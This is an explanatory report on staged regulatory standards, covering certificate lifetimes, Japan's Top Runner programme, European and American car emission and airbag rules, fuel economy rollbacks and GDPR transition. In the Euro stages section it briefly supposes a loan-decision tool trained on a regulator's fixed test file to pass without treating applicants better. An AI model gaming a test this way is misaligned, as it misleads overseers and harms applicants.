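A website certificate is a digital file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site and set up an encrypted connection. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of browser makers and companies that issue certificates, sets the maximum time a certificate can remain valid. In April 2025 it adopted a schedule for shortening it. According to DigiCert, a certificate issuer, the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

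A certificate records the facts as they were on the day it was issued. If the owner later sells the domain, or someone steals the secret key, the wrong party can pass as the domain's owner until the certificate expires. If this happens at a random moment, the certificate has on average half its life left, which is 199 days under the old maximum and less than 24 under the new one. Issuers can revoke a bad certificate early, but the Forum considers revocation too slow and unreliable to depend on. Shorter lives also make it easier to replace old cryptography quickly if researchers find a flaw in it.

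The Forum explains in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) why it chose stages. It could not foresee every effect of the change on the systems that use certificates, so it announced the whole timetable early and kept the option of altering it if problems appeared. The early steps also warn site owners who renew their certificates by hand. These owners renew about once a year under the old limit and would have to do so about eight times a year from 2029. The inconvenience of renewing twice a year during an early step may persuade them to automate the job before it becomes unmanageable.

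Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted for the schedule, five issuers abstained, and no member voted against it. In 2019, a proposal to limit certificates to about one year had failed because most issuers opposed it. The schedule may have passed because it introduced a strict limit in stages. Issuers may also have supported it because they knew by 2025 that the browser makers could act without them. After the 2019 vote, Apple had imposed the one-year limit on its own by having its browser reject longer certificates.

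TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer, abstained because it found the last cut, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes its warning that some sites might fail to automate and go back to unencrypted connections. The stricter limit would then leave their visitors less protected than before. Only the first cut has taken effect, so it is too early to say whether this will happen or how much security the cuts will bring. Issuers are keeping to the timetable. DigiCert cut its own maximum to 199 days on 24 February 2026, nearly three weeks ahead of the deadline.

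### The best performer: Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has regulated the energy efficiency of appliances since 1979, but at first the government based its targets largely on what manufacturers said they could do. The official brochure, *Top Runner Program* (2015), says this may have saved less energy than hoped. Under the method Japan adopted in 1998, officials find the most efficient model of each type of product on the market, allow for likely technical progress, and set a target that every manufacturer must reach three to ten years later.

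The target applies to the average of all the units a manufacturer ships in a category, so a firm can keep selling an inefficient refrigerator that customers like if it sells enough efficient ones to offset it. Officials also avoid basing a target on a unique patented technology or a model too expensive for ordinary buyers. A firm that misses the target may face a recommendation, public naming, an order and finally a fine of up to one million yen. That fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, so large firms probably comply mainly to protect their reputations.

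The results below for periods ending by 2004 come from *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), published by Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ). The rest come from *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025).

| Product | Period | Expected gain (%) | Achieved gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7 | 73.6 |
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4 | 25.7 |
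| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0 | 60.6 |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5 | 55.2 |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0 | 43.0 |
| Freezers | 1998–2004 | 22.9 | 29.6 |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4 | 16.3 |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9 | 72.5 |
| Gas cookers | 2002–2008 | 20.3 | 25.8 |
| Rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
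| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
| Routers | 2006–2010 | 16.3 | 40.9 |

For cars and air conditioners, the percentages measure output per unit of energy. A car that goes 48.8 percent further on a litre uses about 33 percent less fuel for the same trip. The other figures are direct cuts in energy use.

Nearly every product beat its forecast, some by a factor of two, which could mean that the method worked well or that the targets were too easy. The forecasts also don't show what would have happened without the programme. Television makers, for example, were switching to more efficient LED backlights around 2010 in every country. Only air conditioners fell short. They improved by 67.8 percent in the first round but missed a much smaller target in the second, perhaps because manufacturers had already made the cheap improvements.

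The 55.2 percent gain for refrigerators may reflect performance in the laboratory more than savings on electricity bills, because the test in use in 2004 understated consumption. Under that test, the average new refrigerator used 290 kilowatt-hours a year. Japan then introduced a test closer to conditions in real kitchens, which put the average for 2005 at 572.

The figures show little sign of a ratchet effect. Hiding possible efficiency gains is less attractive to firms because Japan has several strong manufacturers in most of these markets and a good result becomes binding only years later. Firms also gain from showing efficient models, because the government publishes efficiency labels and favours such products in its own purchasing.

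Manufacturers can beat a target even when its costs exceed its benefits. *Quantitative Policy Evaluation of the Top Runner Method Household Appliance Efficiency Standards* (Kainou, 2006) found that Japan's appliance standards as a whole were well worth their cost, with benefits of about 180 billion yen. The standards did well for refrigerators, which run all day. For microwave ovens, the costs exceeded the benefits because people use them for a few minutes at a time and there was little efficiency left to gain.

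### Successive laws: Europe's car emission stages

The European Union has tightened its limits on car exhaust in numbered stages since 1992, with new legislation for most of them. For diesel cars, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, was 0.50 grams per kilometre under Euro 3 in 2000. It fell to 0.25 under Euro 4, 0.18 under Euro 5 and 0.08 under Euro 6 in 2014. The legal limit fell by 84 percent in fourteen years, though actual emissions may not have fallen as much.

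The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2014 that actual emissions on the road had fallen by only about 40 percent over those stages, and that the new Euro 6 diesels it examined emitted on average about seven times the limit. Manufacturers had to pass a laboratory test with a gentle driving pattern they knew in advance. They could tune their engines to do well on it, and much of this was legal, or at least nobody stopped it.

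Volkswagen went further, installing software that detected the emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it, as the EPA announced in September 2015. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them around.

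A stricter limit makes this kind of gaming more tempting because it raises the cost of honest compliance but barely changes the cost of cheating. The EU therefore added a road test in 2017 and phased in its limits. New models could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and from 2020 about 1.5 times. The loan law has a similar weakness. If the regulator tests every tool on the same file of old applications every year, Tarn can train its tool on those cases and pass at 4 in 100 without treating real applicants any better. A regulator that tightens the limit should therefore also update the test.

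Another weakness of successive laws is that the next step may not come. In November 2022, the European Commission proposed Euro 7, which would have tightened exhaust limits for cars. Manufacturers and conservative politicians objected that the money would be better spent on electric cars and that new vehicles would become much more expensive, according to Tired Earth's *Cars spared from tighter exhaust standards under Euro 7 deal*. The final law keeps the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars and vans, except that smaller particles are now counted. It adds limits on brake dust, requirements for battery life, and on-board monitoring of emissions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Type-approval of motor vehicles and engines with respect to their emissions* (2024).

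The debate also delayed Euro 7. The standard had been expected in mid-2025, according to RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard*, but began to apply to new types of cars only on 29 November 2026, as Euronews reported in *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026). Diesel cars approved today still face the same laboratory limit on nitrogen oxides as in 2014. IPA, a trade association for the platinum metals used in catalytic converters, complains that cleaner technology exists but manufacturers now have no incentive to sell it. Its members would profit from a stricter limit, but leaving the limit unchanged does remove that incentive.

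It is less clear whether legislators were wrong to stop. If electric cars soon replace diesels, a costly redesign of diesel engines would bring benefits for only a few years. A new law could take this into account, unlike a fixed schedule written in 2007. But when each stage needs a new law, a manufacturer cannot tell what the next stage will require, and may find it cheaper to lobby against it than to prepare for it.

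### An open clause: security under the GDPR

A legal standard can also rise without set steps. Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures that suit the risk, taking into account the "state of the art" and the cost of the measures, among other things. It names a few examples, such as encryption, but sets no technical minimum. As security practice improves, organisations have to do more to comply with the same text.

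A small club with a mailing list does not need the same security as a bank, so lawyers overstate the duty when they describe it, as they sometimes do, as a duty to match the state of the art. In German law, which many lawyers follow when interpreting the phrase, the state of the art lies between what most practitioners already do and what scientists have only just discovered.

Two fines show how the clause works. In 2018 a German regulator fined the chat site Knuddels 20,000 euros for storing users' passwords as readable text, which let hackers publish them. The GDPR has no rule on storing passwords, but scrambling them had been normal practice for many years. In 2020 the British regulator fined British Airways £20 million over an attack that exposed the data of more than 400,000 customers. It pointed to protections, such as a second proof of identity at login, that were available and not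 excessively expensive.

Both firms learned what the clause required of them only after the damage was done, which is the main objection to open clauses. Under the certificate schedule, a website owner knows in 2025 what the limit will be in 2029. Under Article 32, a firm has to guess what a regulator will later consider standard practice, and may overspend out of caution or carelessly risk doing too little. Official guidance can reduce the guesswork, but detailed guidance starts to resemble a fixed standard and needs updating like one.

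It is also hard to say how well the clause has worked because, unlike refrigerator standards, it sets no target to compare with results, and fines reveal little about firms that were never attacked. The main argument for the clause is that a fixed list of required defences would go out of date. Attackers change their methods within months, and a list written in 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR, would have serious gaps by now.

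### Who can afford the next step?

Each new limit brings further fixed costs for testing, documentation and customer updates. These costs burden small firms most, so a large firm may welcome frequent steps. A large firm can also gain by helping to define the steps, either by making the best-performing product, which sets the target, or by sitting on the committee that decides what counts as state of the art.

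How much rising standards favour incumbents depends on whether small firms can get ready-made tools to meet them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, issues free short-lived website certificates that software can renew automatically, so the owner of a small website may hardly notice when certificate lifetimes are shortened. Large organisations with old equipment that cannot renew automatically may have more trouble. A small maker of loan tools has no such free service for collecting better data.

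Later steps also tend to cost more and bring less benefit, as seems to have happened with standards for microwave ovens and perhaps air conditioners. Suppose banks use loan tools to process 100,000 applications a year, and each wrong decision does 300 euros of harm. The costs in the table are invented, but they rise with each step, as costs usually do.

| Step | Wrong decisions avoided per year | Benefit (million euros) | Cost (million euros) | Net |
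|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 8 in 100 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| 8 to 6 in 100 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 6 to 4 in 100 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| All three | 7,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |

The whole schedule passes a cost-benefit test, with a net gain of 0.5 million euros a year, but stopping at 6 in 100 would raise the gain to 0.8 million. A parliament that looks only at the total would adopt the last step without noticing that it does more harm than good. It makes sense to assess each step separately and to review the later ones when better figures are available. But any review that can cancel a step gives firms a reason to wait for the outcome and to make the step look expensive.

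A best-performer rule avoids some of this guesswork, because officials can see what the best product costs before requiring everyone to match it. It is much less useful when even the best product does serious harm, because the target stays close to what the leading firm has already chosen to build.

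## Did deadlines set ahead of the technology work for American cars?

In 1970, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90 percent cuts in car emissions, which no car on the market could achieve. The cuts applied to hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel, which helps form smog) and carbon monoxide starting with the 1975 models, and to nitrogen oxides a year later. That same year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule intended to put airbags in new cars from July 1973. Cars met most of the exhaust limits five or six years late, and airbags became standard equipment about fifteen years later than planned.

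### Limits based on health

Senator Edmund Muskie, who led work on the law, thought Congress should first decide what public health required, even if that meant asking industry for what seemed impossible. General Motors' president replied that this "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required" (quoted in Moore, *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*). Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage" to the American economy.

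The carmakers had reason to say the deadline was short. Ford needed 44 to 60 months to make a significant design change, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). The law passed at the end of 1970, and the 1975 models went on sale about 45 months later, in the autumn of 1974. That would have been tight even for a technology that already worked. The companies also couldn't pool their research, because a legal settlement had barred them since 1969 from sharing work on emission controls (Vinsel, *Establishing the State of the Art*).

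### The one-year suspension

The law let the EPA suspend the limits for one year if the suspension was essential to the public interest and the company had made every good-faith effort to comply. The company also had to show that the technology was not available in time, and the National Academy of Sciences' study must not have indicated otherwise. This was an early **conditional extension**, which gives extra time only to firms that have taken stated steps towards compliance.

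Volvo, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester applied for a one-year suspension of the deadline in 1972, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all. The four American firms challenged the refusals in court, and the court told him to reconsider. It reasoned that a wrong refusal would do more damage than a wrong suspension, because factories might close if the technology failed, while an unneeded extra year would mean one year of dirtier new cars.

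The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces Ruckelshaus's second decision, from April 1973. By then the technology looked promising. General Motors had driven six test cars for the required 50,000 miles, after which three met the 1975 limits and two almost did. Ruckelshaus thought models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass.

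The bigger worry was mass production. The industry would need about ten million catalytic converters in the first year, and nobody had made them on that scale. To keep the 1975 date possible, carmakers had committed money to factories and tools while engineers were still changing the design. They had also skipped their usual trial of a new technology on part of their range. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted the warnings about mass production if they had come only from carmakers. But a manufacturer of catalyst components gave the same warning in the strongest terms, even though it would lose sales if the deadline were delayed.

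Ruckelshaus granted the extra year and set interim limits. The limits for California, which had about 10 percent of national sales, were strict enough to require converters on all new passenger cars there. The looser limits elsewhere still cut permitted hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by about half from 1974 levels. Staging the requirement by place gave every large manufacturer practice at making converters, and a production problem would have disrupted a tenth of the market instead of all of it.

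The good-faith condition seems to have had less effect. Chrysler got the extra year too, although it had spent only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford and some people suspected it of stalling.

### From interim limits to the full targets

The extra year turned into several. The limits below come from Chen and colleagues and are in grams per mile.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
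|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original target for 1975 (nitrogen oxides: 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975–1976 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–1979 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

In 1977 Congress moved the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Even then, the EPA let about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide per mile.

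During the five model years of delay, the interim limits still achieved a little over half of the reduction that the original law would have made in the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits. The original law would have cut the hydrocarbon limit by 2.59 grams in 1975, and the interim limit cut it by 1.5 grams, or 58 percent of that amount. For carbon monoxide, the figure was 53 percent. The nitrogen oxide limit did not fall until 1977.

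Most of the improvement came from the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe whose thin coating of platinum or a similar metal helps burn off leftover fuel and carbon monoxide. About 85 percent of 1975 cars had one, more than Ruckelshaus expected, since he had set the national limits so that most models could meet them without converters. The 1973 oil embargo was probably part of the reason. Engineers could also reduce pollution by adjusting the engine, but that used more fuel, which buyers had begun to care about.

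Because the limits were performance standards, firms did not have to use catalytic converters. Honda and Mazda met them with unusual engines instead. Chrysler first relied on electronic control of the fuel mixture, then adopted converters in 1977 when that was no longer enough. From about 1980, most carmakers installed three-way converters, which also remove nitrogen oxides. These need a very precise mix of air and fuel, so the cars needed sensors and computer controls as well.

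Converters also depended on the oil industry, because lead in petrol ruins the catalyst and about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead in the early 1970s. In 1973 the EPA therefore ordered filling stations to offer an unleaded grade. McGarity (1994) recounts in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* that oil companies said they could not clean their tanks and pipes in time. They lost in court, although the EPA later gave them a delay. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so some drivers put it in their new cars and destroyed the converters.

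### What it cost

In 1973 the EPA expected the controls on a 1975 car to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model. The cost rose as the limits tightened. Chen and colleagues collected estimates of $875 to $1,350, in 2002 dollars, for the equipment on a 1981 car. Costs then fell slightly until 1994 as manufacturers improved their designs.

The first year of a new limit was especially expensive because firms had to buy tools for stopgap technology that they soon replaced, the same cost of haste as in the loan example. But the first converters improved fuel economy and reduced maintenance. A driver saved a net $65 by one estimate and $310 by another.

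In a later comparison by the EPA, its own cost forecasts fell within 20 percent of the actual figure, while manufacturers' ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. The EPA was assessing its own forecasts, but Chen and colleagues also conclude that the industry's were generally more inflated. Iacocca's prediction fared badly, as the limits had only a minor effect on total car sales. Chen and colleagues could not detect the cost of the limits in car price changes, which recessions and oil shocks affected far more.

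### Tightening again from 1990

Congress next tightened the limits in 1990, requiring cuts of 35 percent in hydrocarbons and 60 percent in nitrogen oxides by 1994. That brought nitrogen oxides down to 0.4 grams, eighteen years after the original deadline. An EPA rule phased in from 2004 to 2009 left hydrocarbons 98 percent and carbon monoxide 95 percent below the levels of an uncontrolled 1965 car.

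The method had changed by 1990, however. Moore, a former lawyer for the Senate committee in charge of the Act, complains that the 1990 limits essentially copied those already in place in California. They required existing technology, and on a slower schedule. Moore finds this odd because a House committee had just reviewed the 1970 approach and written that "the theory worked."

Moore is even harsher on the 1990 deadlines for clean air in cities. An area that missed its deadline got a new one up to five years later, which the EPA could extend to ten years. The law did not limit how often an area could miss a deadline and get a new one. Under the 1970 law, by contrast, only Congress could grant long delays, so legislators had to vote for them in public.

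### The airbag rule

The airbag rule was a response to low seat belt use. Nearly four in five American cars had belts by 1970, but only 25 to 30 percent of motorists used them. NHTSA therefore required passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, for front seats from 1 July 1973 and for all seats a year later. The rule was formally a performance standard that required a car to protect a dummy in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour, but the transportation secretary had made clear that the government wanted airbags.

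General Motors took the rule seriously at first. As Lee and colleagues recount, it tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets, ordered 100,000 sets of sensors and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models. It sold only about 10,000 by 1976, then gave up and joined the opposition to the rule. Ford had preferred an interlock, a device that stops a car from starting until the occupants buckle up, and NHTSA had accepted it as an alternative in 1971. General Motors' airbags sold poorly even though drivers hated the interlock and cars with airbags didn't need one. There was also concern that an inflating bag could hurt someone sitting out of position.

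NHTSA cancelled the passive-restraint requirement in 1981, under President Reagan. The Supreme Court told the agency to reconsider in 1983, and in 1984 NHTSA reinstated the requirement, phased in by share of sales. Passive restraints had to be in 10 percent of cars from the 1987 model year, 25 percent from 1988, 40 percent from 1989 and all cars from 1990 on. Chrysler made airbags standard in all its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began to install them in 1989. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags in all cars made from September 1997 and all light trucks made from September 1998.

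Some researchers attribute this second start to buyers, who had become willing to pay for safety. The effect of that demand is hard to separate from the effect of the rule, since the staged requirement was taking effect in the same years.

### Did the rules produce inventions?

Lee and colleagues tried to measure the effect of both rules by counting American patents. They searched by keyword and by patent class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety, mostly from 1968 to 1998. They then estimated how the number of patents in a year depended on what the required equipment had cost a year earlier. In simplified form, their model is

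expected patents = exp(a + b log C + cP + d)

Here C is the previous year's cost of the equipment, a proxy for how strict the rules were. P is the number of car patents of all kinds, included so that a general boom in car research is not mistaken for an effect of regulation. The term d is a separate adjustment for each year. The number of interest, b, is roughly the percentage change in patents when the cost rises by 1 percent.

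| Technology | Patents | b | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety | 6,357 | 0.356 | Yes |
| Airbags | 2,342 | 0.907 | Yes |
| Seat belts | 1,483 | 0.386 | No |
| All emission control | 2,108 | −0.085 | No |
| Catalysts | 635 | 0.004 | No |
| Electronic controls | 574 | 0.013 | No |

A 10 percent rise in the cost of safety equipment was followed a year later by about 3.5 percent more safety patents and 9 percent more airbag patents. For emission control, cost made no measurable difference to patenting. At first this seems the opposite of what one would expect, since the emission rule was the one that changed cars on time, or nearly so.

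Lee and colleagues attribute the emission result to the 1980s, when the equipment stayed expensive but the limits did not change, so firms had little reason to invent more. They rely instead on the yearly adjustments, which are positive and significant in every year from 1971 to 1979 and from 1990 to 1997, and mostly close to zero in between. Patenting also peaked a few years before the strictest limits applied, as expected if firms were preparing for them.

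The explanation is plausible, but the statistics support it less than they seem to. The emission model estimates 31 coefficients from 31 yearly totals, so it would fit almost any history of patents. A yearly adjustment also picks up everything else that happened that year, such as an oil shock. The safety result relies on equipment costs, which rise when firms put airbags in more cars, so it cannot show whether regulators or customers persuaded them to.

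Patents are an imperfect measure. Firms do not patent every invention, and a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. A patent also doesn't mean the product is on sale. Safety had three times as many patents as emission control, but drivers still waited until the late 1980s for airbags.

Lee and colleagues ran a separate test on American firms' patents, controlling for foreign firms' patenting. American firms patented unusually heavily on emission control from 1971 to 1974, but in the 1990s they did so only in 1991. This gives some support to the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, at least for the first few years of a demanding rule.

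### Who could move the deadline

The two rules covered the same companies in the same decade, so the difference between them is unusually informative. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute it to politics and procedure rather than to the complexity or cost of the devices. Their earlier work stressed who could grant a delay. The EPA could grant one year, after hearings and on strict conditions, and carmakers had to persuade Congress for anything longer. NHTSA could change its own dates, so lobbying it was more likely to succeed.

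Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a black box. Gerard and Lave assume that carmakers had a workable airbag by 1973 because some cars had one. But even when a device is in a test fleet, suppliers may be far from able to build it reliably by the million. Ruckelshaus had the same concern about converters.

Both accounts are probably partly right, but Lee and colleagues' own data seem to favour Gerard and Lave's. The yearly adjustments for airbag patents are positive from 1971 to 1973, while the deadline was close. They are negative in every year from 1974 to 1989, and lowest in 1983, while the rule remained cancelled. If technical difficulty had been the only obstacle, one would expect firms to have kept working on airbags, but they seem to have lost interest once nobody was going to make them solve the problem.

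Airbags and emissions controls also differed in who benefited. A driver who pays for an airbag gets the protection, so a market could eventually develop without a rule, but cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that in 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, expected that individual buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car and that the government would have to step in. A slipped deadline therefore does more damage when nobody would buy the product voluntarily.

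### Were the missed dates a failure?

The 1970 law failed to make cars meet its limits by its deadlines. It also failed to give Americans clean air on time. In the late 1980s, about half of them still lived in areas that violated the health standards. Cars were only partly to blame, and Americans were by then driving nearly a trillion more miles a year than in 1970.

Three comparisons suggest that a demanding deadline got catalytic converters into cars sooner than a softer one would have. Before 1970, federal limits followed the technology, and Congress found that too slow. In the 1980s, when the limits stayed the same, patenting on emission control fell. And when the airbag deadline was postponed, General Motors dropped the airbags it had already put on sale.

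California would have tightened its limits even without the 1970 law, which complicates the argument. For 1975 it wanted limits of 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 17 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Federal limits had usually followed California's by a year or more, so the country might have reached similar levels without the law. But the federal targets were less than half of California's for hydrocarbons and a fifth for carbon monoxide, and without the law carmakers would have had much less reason to try to cut emissions that far.

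On balance, the emission deadlines seem to have worked, though late. It probably helped that prototypes were already close to the limits by 1973, so the rule did not depend on a device that nobody had built. It probably also helped that each postponement came with an interim limit, so carmakers had to improve their cars during the delay. The airbag rule had no comparable intermediate step, and when its date slipped, most new cars went without airbags.

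### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

Fuel economy limits show that a standard that is set to rise can later be lowered. NHTSA sets them as an average across all the cars a manufacturer sells in a model year. In 2024 it adopted limits that would have raised the average for cars and light trucks from 39.1 miles per gallon to about 50.4 by 2031, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025).

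The Trump administration began to undo this in June 2025 with a rule declaring the earlier limits unlawful. It argues in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Key Step* that the law forbids the agency to consider electric cars when setting the limits, and that the previous administration had done so. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the limits to zero. General Motors had paid $128.2 million in fines for 2016 and 2017.

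NHTSA's head signed the final replacement rule on 25 September 2026. The agency now expects an average of 34.9 miles per gallon in 2031, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). That is below the old schedule's starting point of 39.1, although the two figures are not fully comparable because the new rule also changes how NHTSA classifies vehicles.

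The yearly increases have nearly disappeared. Lewis (2026), commenting for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, lists them for passenger cars. The old limits rose by 8 percent in each of the 2024 and 2025 model years, 10 percent in 2026 and 2 percent a year after that, for a total of about 42 percent by 2031. Under the December 2025 proposal for the new rule, the total over the same eight years was about 3 percent.

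The government expects the change to cut the average price of a new car by $1,300 and save $138 billion over five years, according to the US Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*. It also expects 1,900 fewer deaths, on the familiar argument that lower prices would lead more people to replace old cars with new ones.

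Critics quoted in NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) doubt that the savings are so simple. The price of a car is only part of the cost of owning it. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year uses about 106 gallons more at 34.9 miles per gallon than at 50.4. At $3 a gallon, the extra fuel costs about $317 a year, which would cancel the $1,300 saving in roughly four years. This estimate is rough because the mileage figures are fleet averages that include electric cars, so they do not describe a typical petrol car.

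In February 2026 the EPA went further on greenhouse gases, withdrawing its 2009 finding that they endanger public health and welfare, and with it every greenhouse gas limit for cars and trucks. According to the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), manufacturers have no further greenhouse gas duties, even for vehicles they have already built. The limits on traditional pollutants remain, including those that began with the 1970 law.

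The repeal took effect in April, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) expects the lawsuits against it to reach the Supreme Court. The EPA dropped its scientific arguments and now defends the repeal on legal grounds. In *Eliminating the Foundation*, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) argue that the repeal is vulnerable because the legal case still depends on the scientific claim that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter.

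These reversals fit Gerard and Lave's explanation. Congress wrote the 1970s exhaust limits into the law itself, and attempts to roll them back for 1983 models failed. The fuel economy and greenhouse gas limits were agency rules, so a new administration could replace them without a vote in Congress.

The fuel economy reset also reaches back to the 2022 model year. Manufacturers that spent money to meet the 2024 and 2025 limits cannot recover it, while those that bet on a reset avoided the expense. Congress protects makers of heavy vehicles somewhat from sudden changes by requiring at least four model years of lead time and three of stability, as NHTSA notes in a rule on trucks. That requirement does not cover passenger cars.

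## What did the transition periods of data protection laws achieve?

The EU never moved the deadline for its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), unlike the deadlines for cleaner cars, which slipped by years. It adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016, and firms had to comply from 25 May 2018, nearly 25 months later. All the duties began on that date for firms of every size. The GDPR didn't exempt data that firms already held, so a mailing list from 2009 had to meet the new rules on the same day as a list started that morning. Many firms doubted that their existing permissions were good enough, and in May 2018 they sent large numbers of emails asking people to agree again.

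Much of the GDPR was familiar from a 1995 directive, which already required firms to have a legal ground for using personal data and to keep it secure. A law-abiding firm therefore only had to meet the requirements that were new. The biggest change was that regulators could now fine a firm up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its annual revenue, whichever was larger.

### How ready were firms and authorities?

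In spring 2018 the Ponemon Institute questioned more than 1,000 companies in the United States and Europe for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. About half expected to be ready by 25 May, and 40 percent expected to comply after that date. Shortly after the deadline, Dimensional Research surveyed 600 people who handled privacy at American, British and other European firms. Only 20 percent said their firm fully complied, and 27 percent said it had not begun to implement the rules. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, paid for that survey.

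Both sponsors benefit when firms feel they are behind, and the respondents rated their own readiness. Even so, a large share of firms seem to have been unready after two years.

One reason is that many firms started late. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked interest in the law through Google searches, comments on developer forums and edits to its Wikipedia article. All three rose slowly from 2016 and peaked in the quarter when the law began to apply. These don't measure compliance work, and large firms may have had lawyers preparing long before. But the pattern fits the worry that firms leave much of a long lead time unused.

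Waiting to comply was partly reasonable, because official guidance also came late. The EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published draft guidelines on consent in late 2017 and revised them on 10 April 2018, 45 days before the deadline. An app developer who redesigned a consent screen in 2016 risked having to redesign it again. Member states also had to pass laws to fill in parts of the regulation, and by January 2018 only Germany and Austria had done so.

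Many data protection authorities were also unprepared. When Reuters surveyed them in May 2018, 17 of the 24 that replied said they lacked the money, or would at first lack the legal powers, that they needed.

GDPR fines started slowly. In the first nine months, authorities in eleven countries imposed about 56 million euros in fines, of which 50 million was a single French fine on Google. By April 2022 there had been 1,054 fines totaling more than 1.6 billion euros, according to a count by the law firm CMS that Janßen and colleagues cite. Two of them, 746 million for Amazon and 225 million for WhatsApp, made up about 60 percent of the total. The law firm DLA Piper put the total at 5.88 billion euros by January 2025.

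Although the GDPR contained no enforcement pause, a firm that was a few months late in 2018 ran little risk of a large fine. This probably gave extra time to firms that guessed the risk was low, but didn't help cautious firms that took the date seriously. The later growth in fines shows that authorities became more active and pursued larger companies. It is a poor measure of how many firms comply, because a handful of cases make up most of the total.

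### Did the law drive apps off the market?

Janßen and colleagues collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps rose to 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell about 32 percent by the end of 2018. They conclude that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2 percent.

The researchers found many apps only months after their launch, so a raw count would be too low for the latest quarters. They corrected for this by allowing the same amount of time to find apps from each quarter, for example by counting only apps found in the quarter they launched.

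Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The new apps that were never released could matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand to estimate that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would fall by 32 percent in the long run. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better privacy that consumers don't notice.

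A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that every app would soon have to support a reasonably recent version of Android, and it then removed old apps for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April. The count held steady for a month, then fell by a further 750,000 between 19 May and October. In Janßen and colleagues' model, existing apps leave only when the law takes effect, so the losses in March and April look like Google's doing.

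Apple's store is a useful comparison because Apple had always removed outdated apps. The number of apps there stayed level between the first and second quarters of 2018, then slipped from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, with no similar collapse. The critique concludes that the study overestimates the law's effect on exits, though it accepts that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable.

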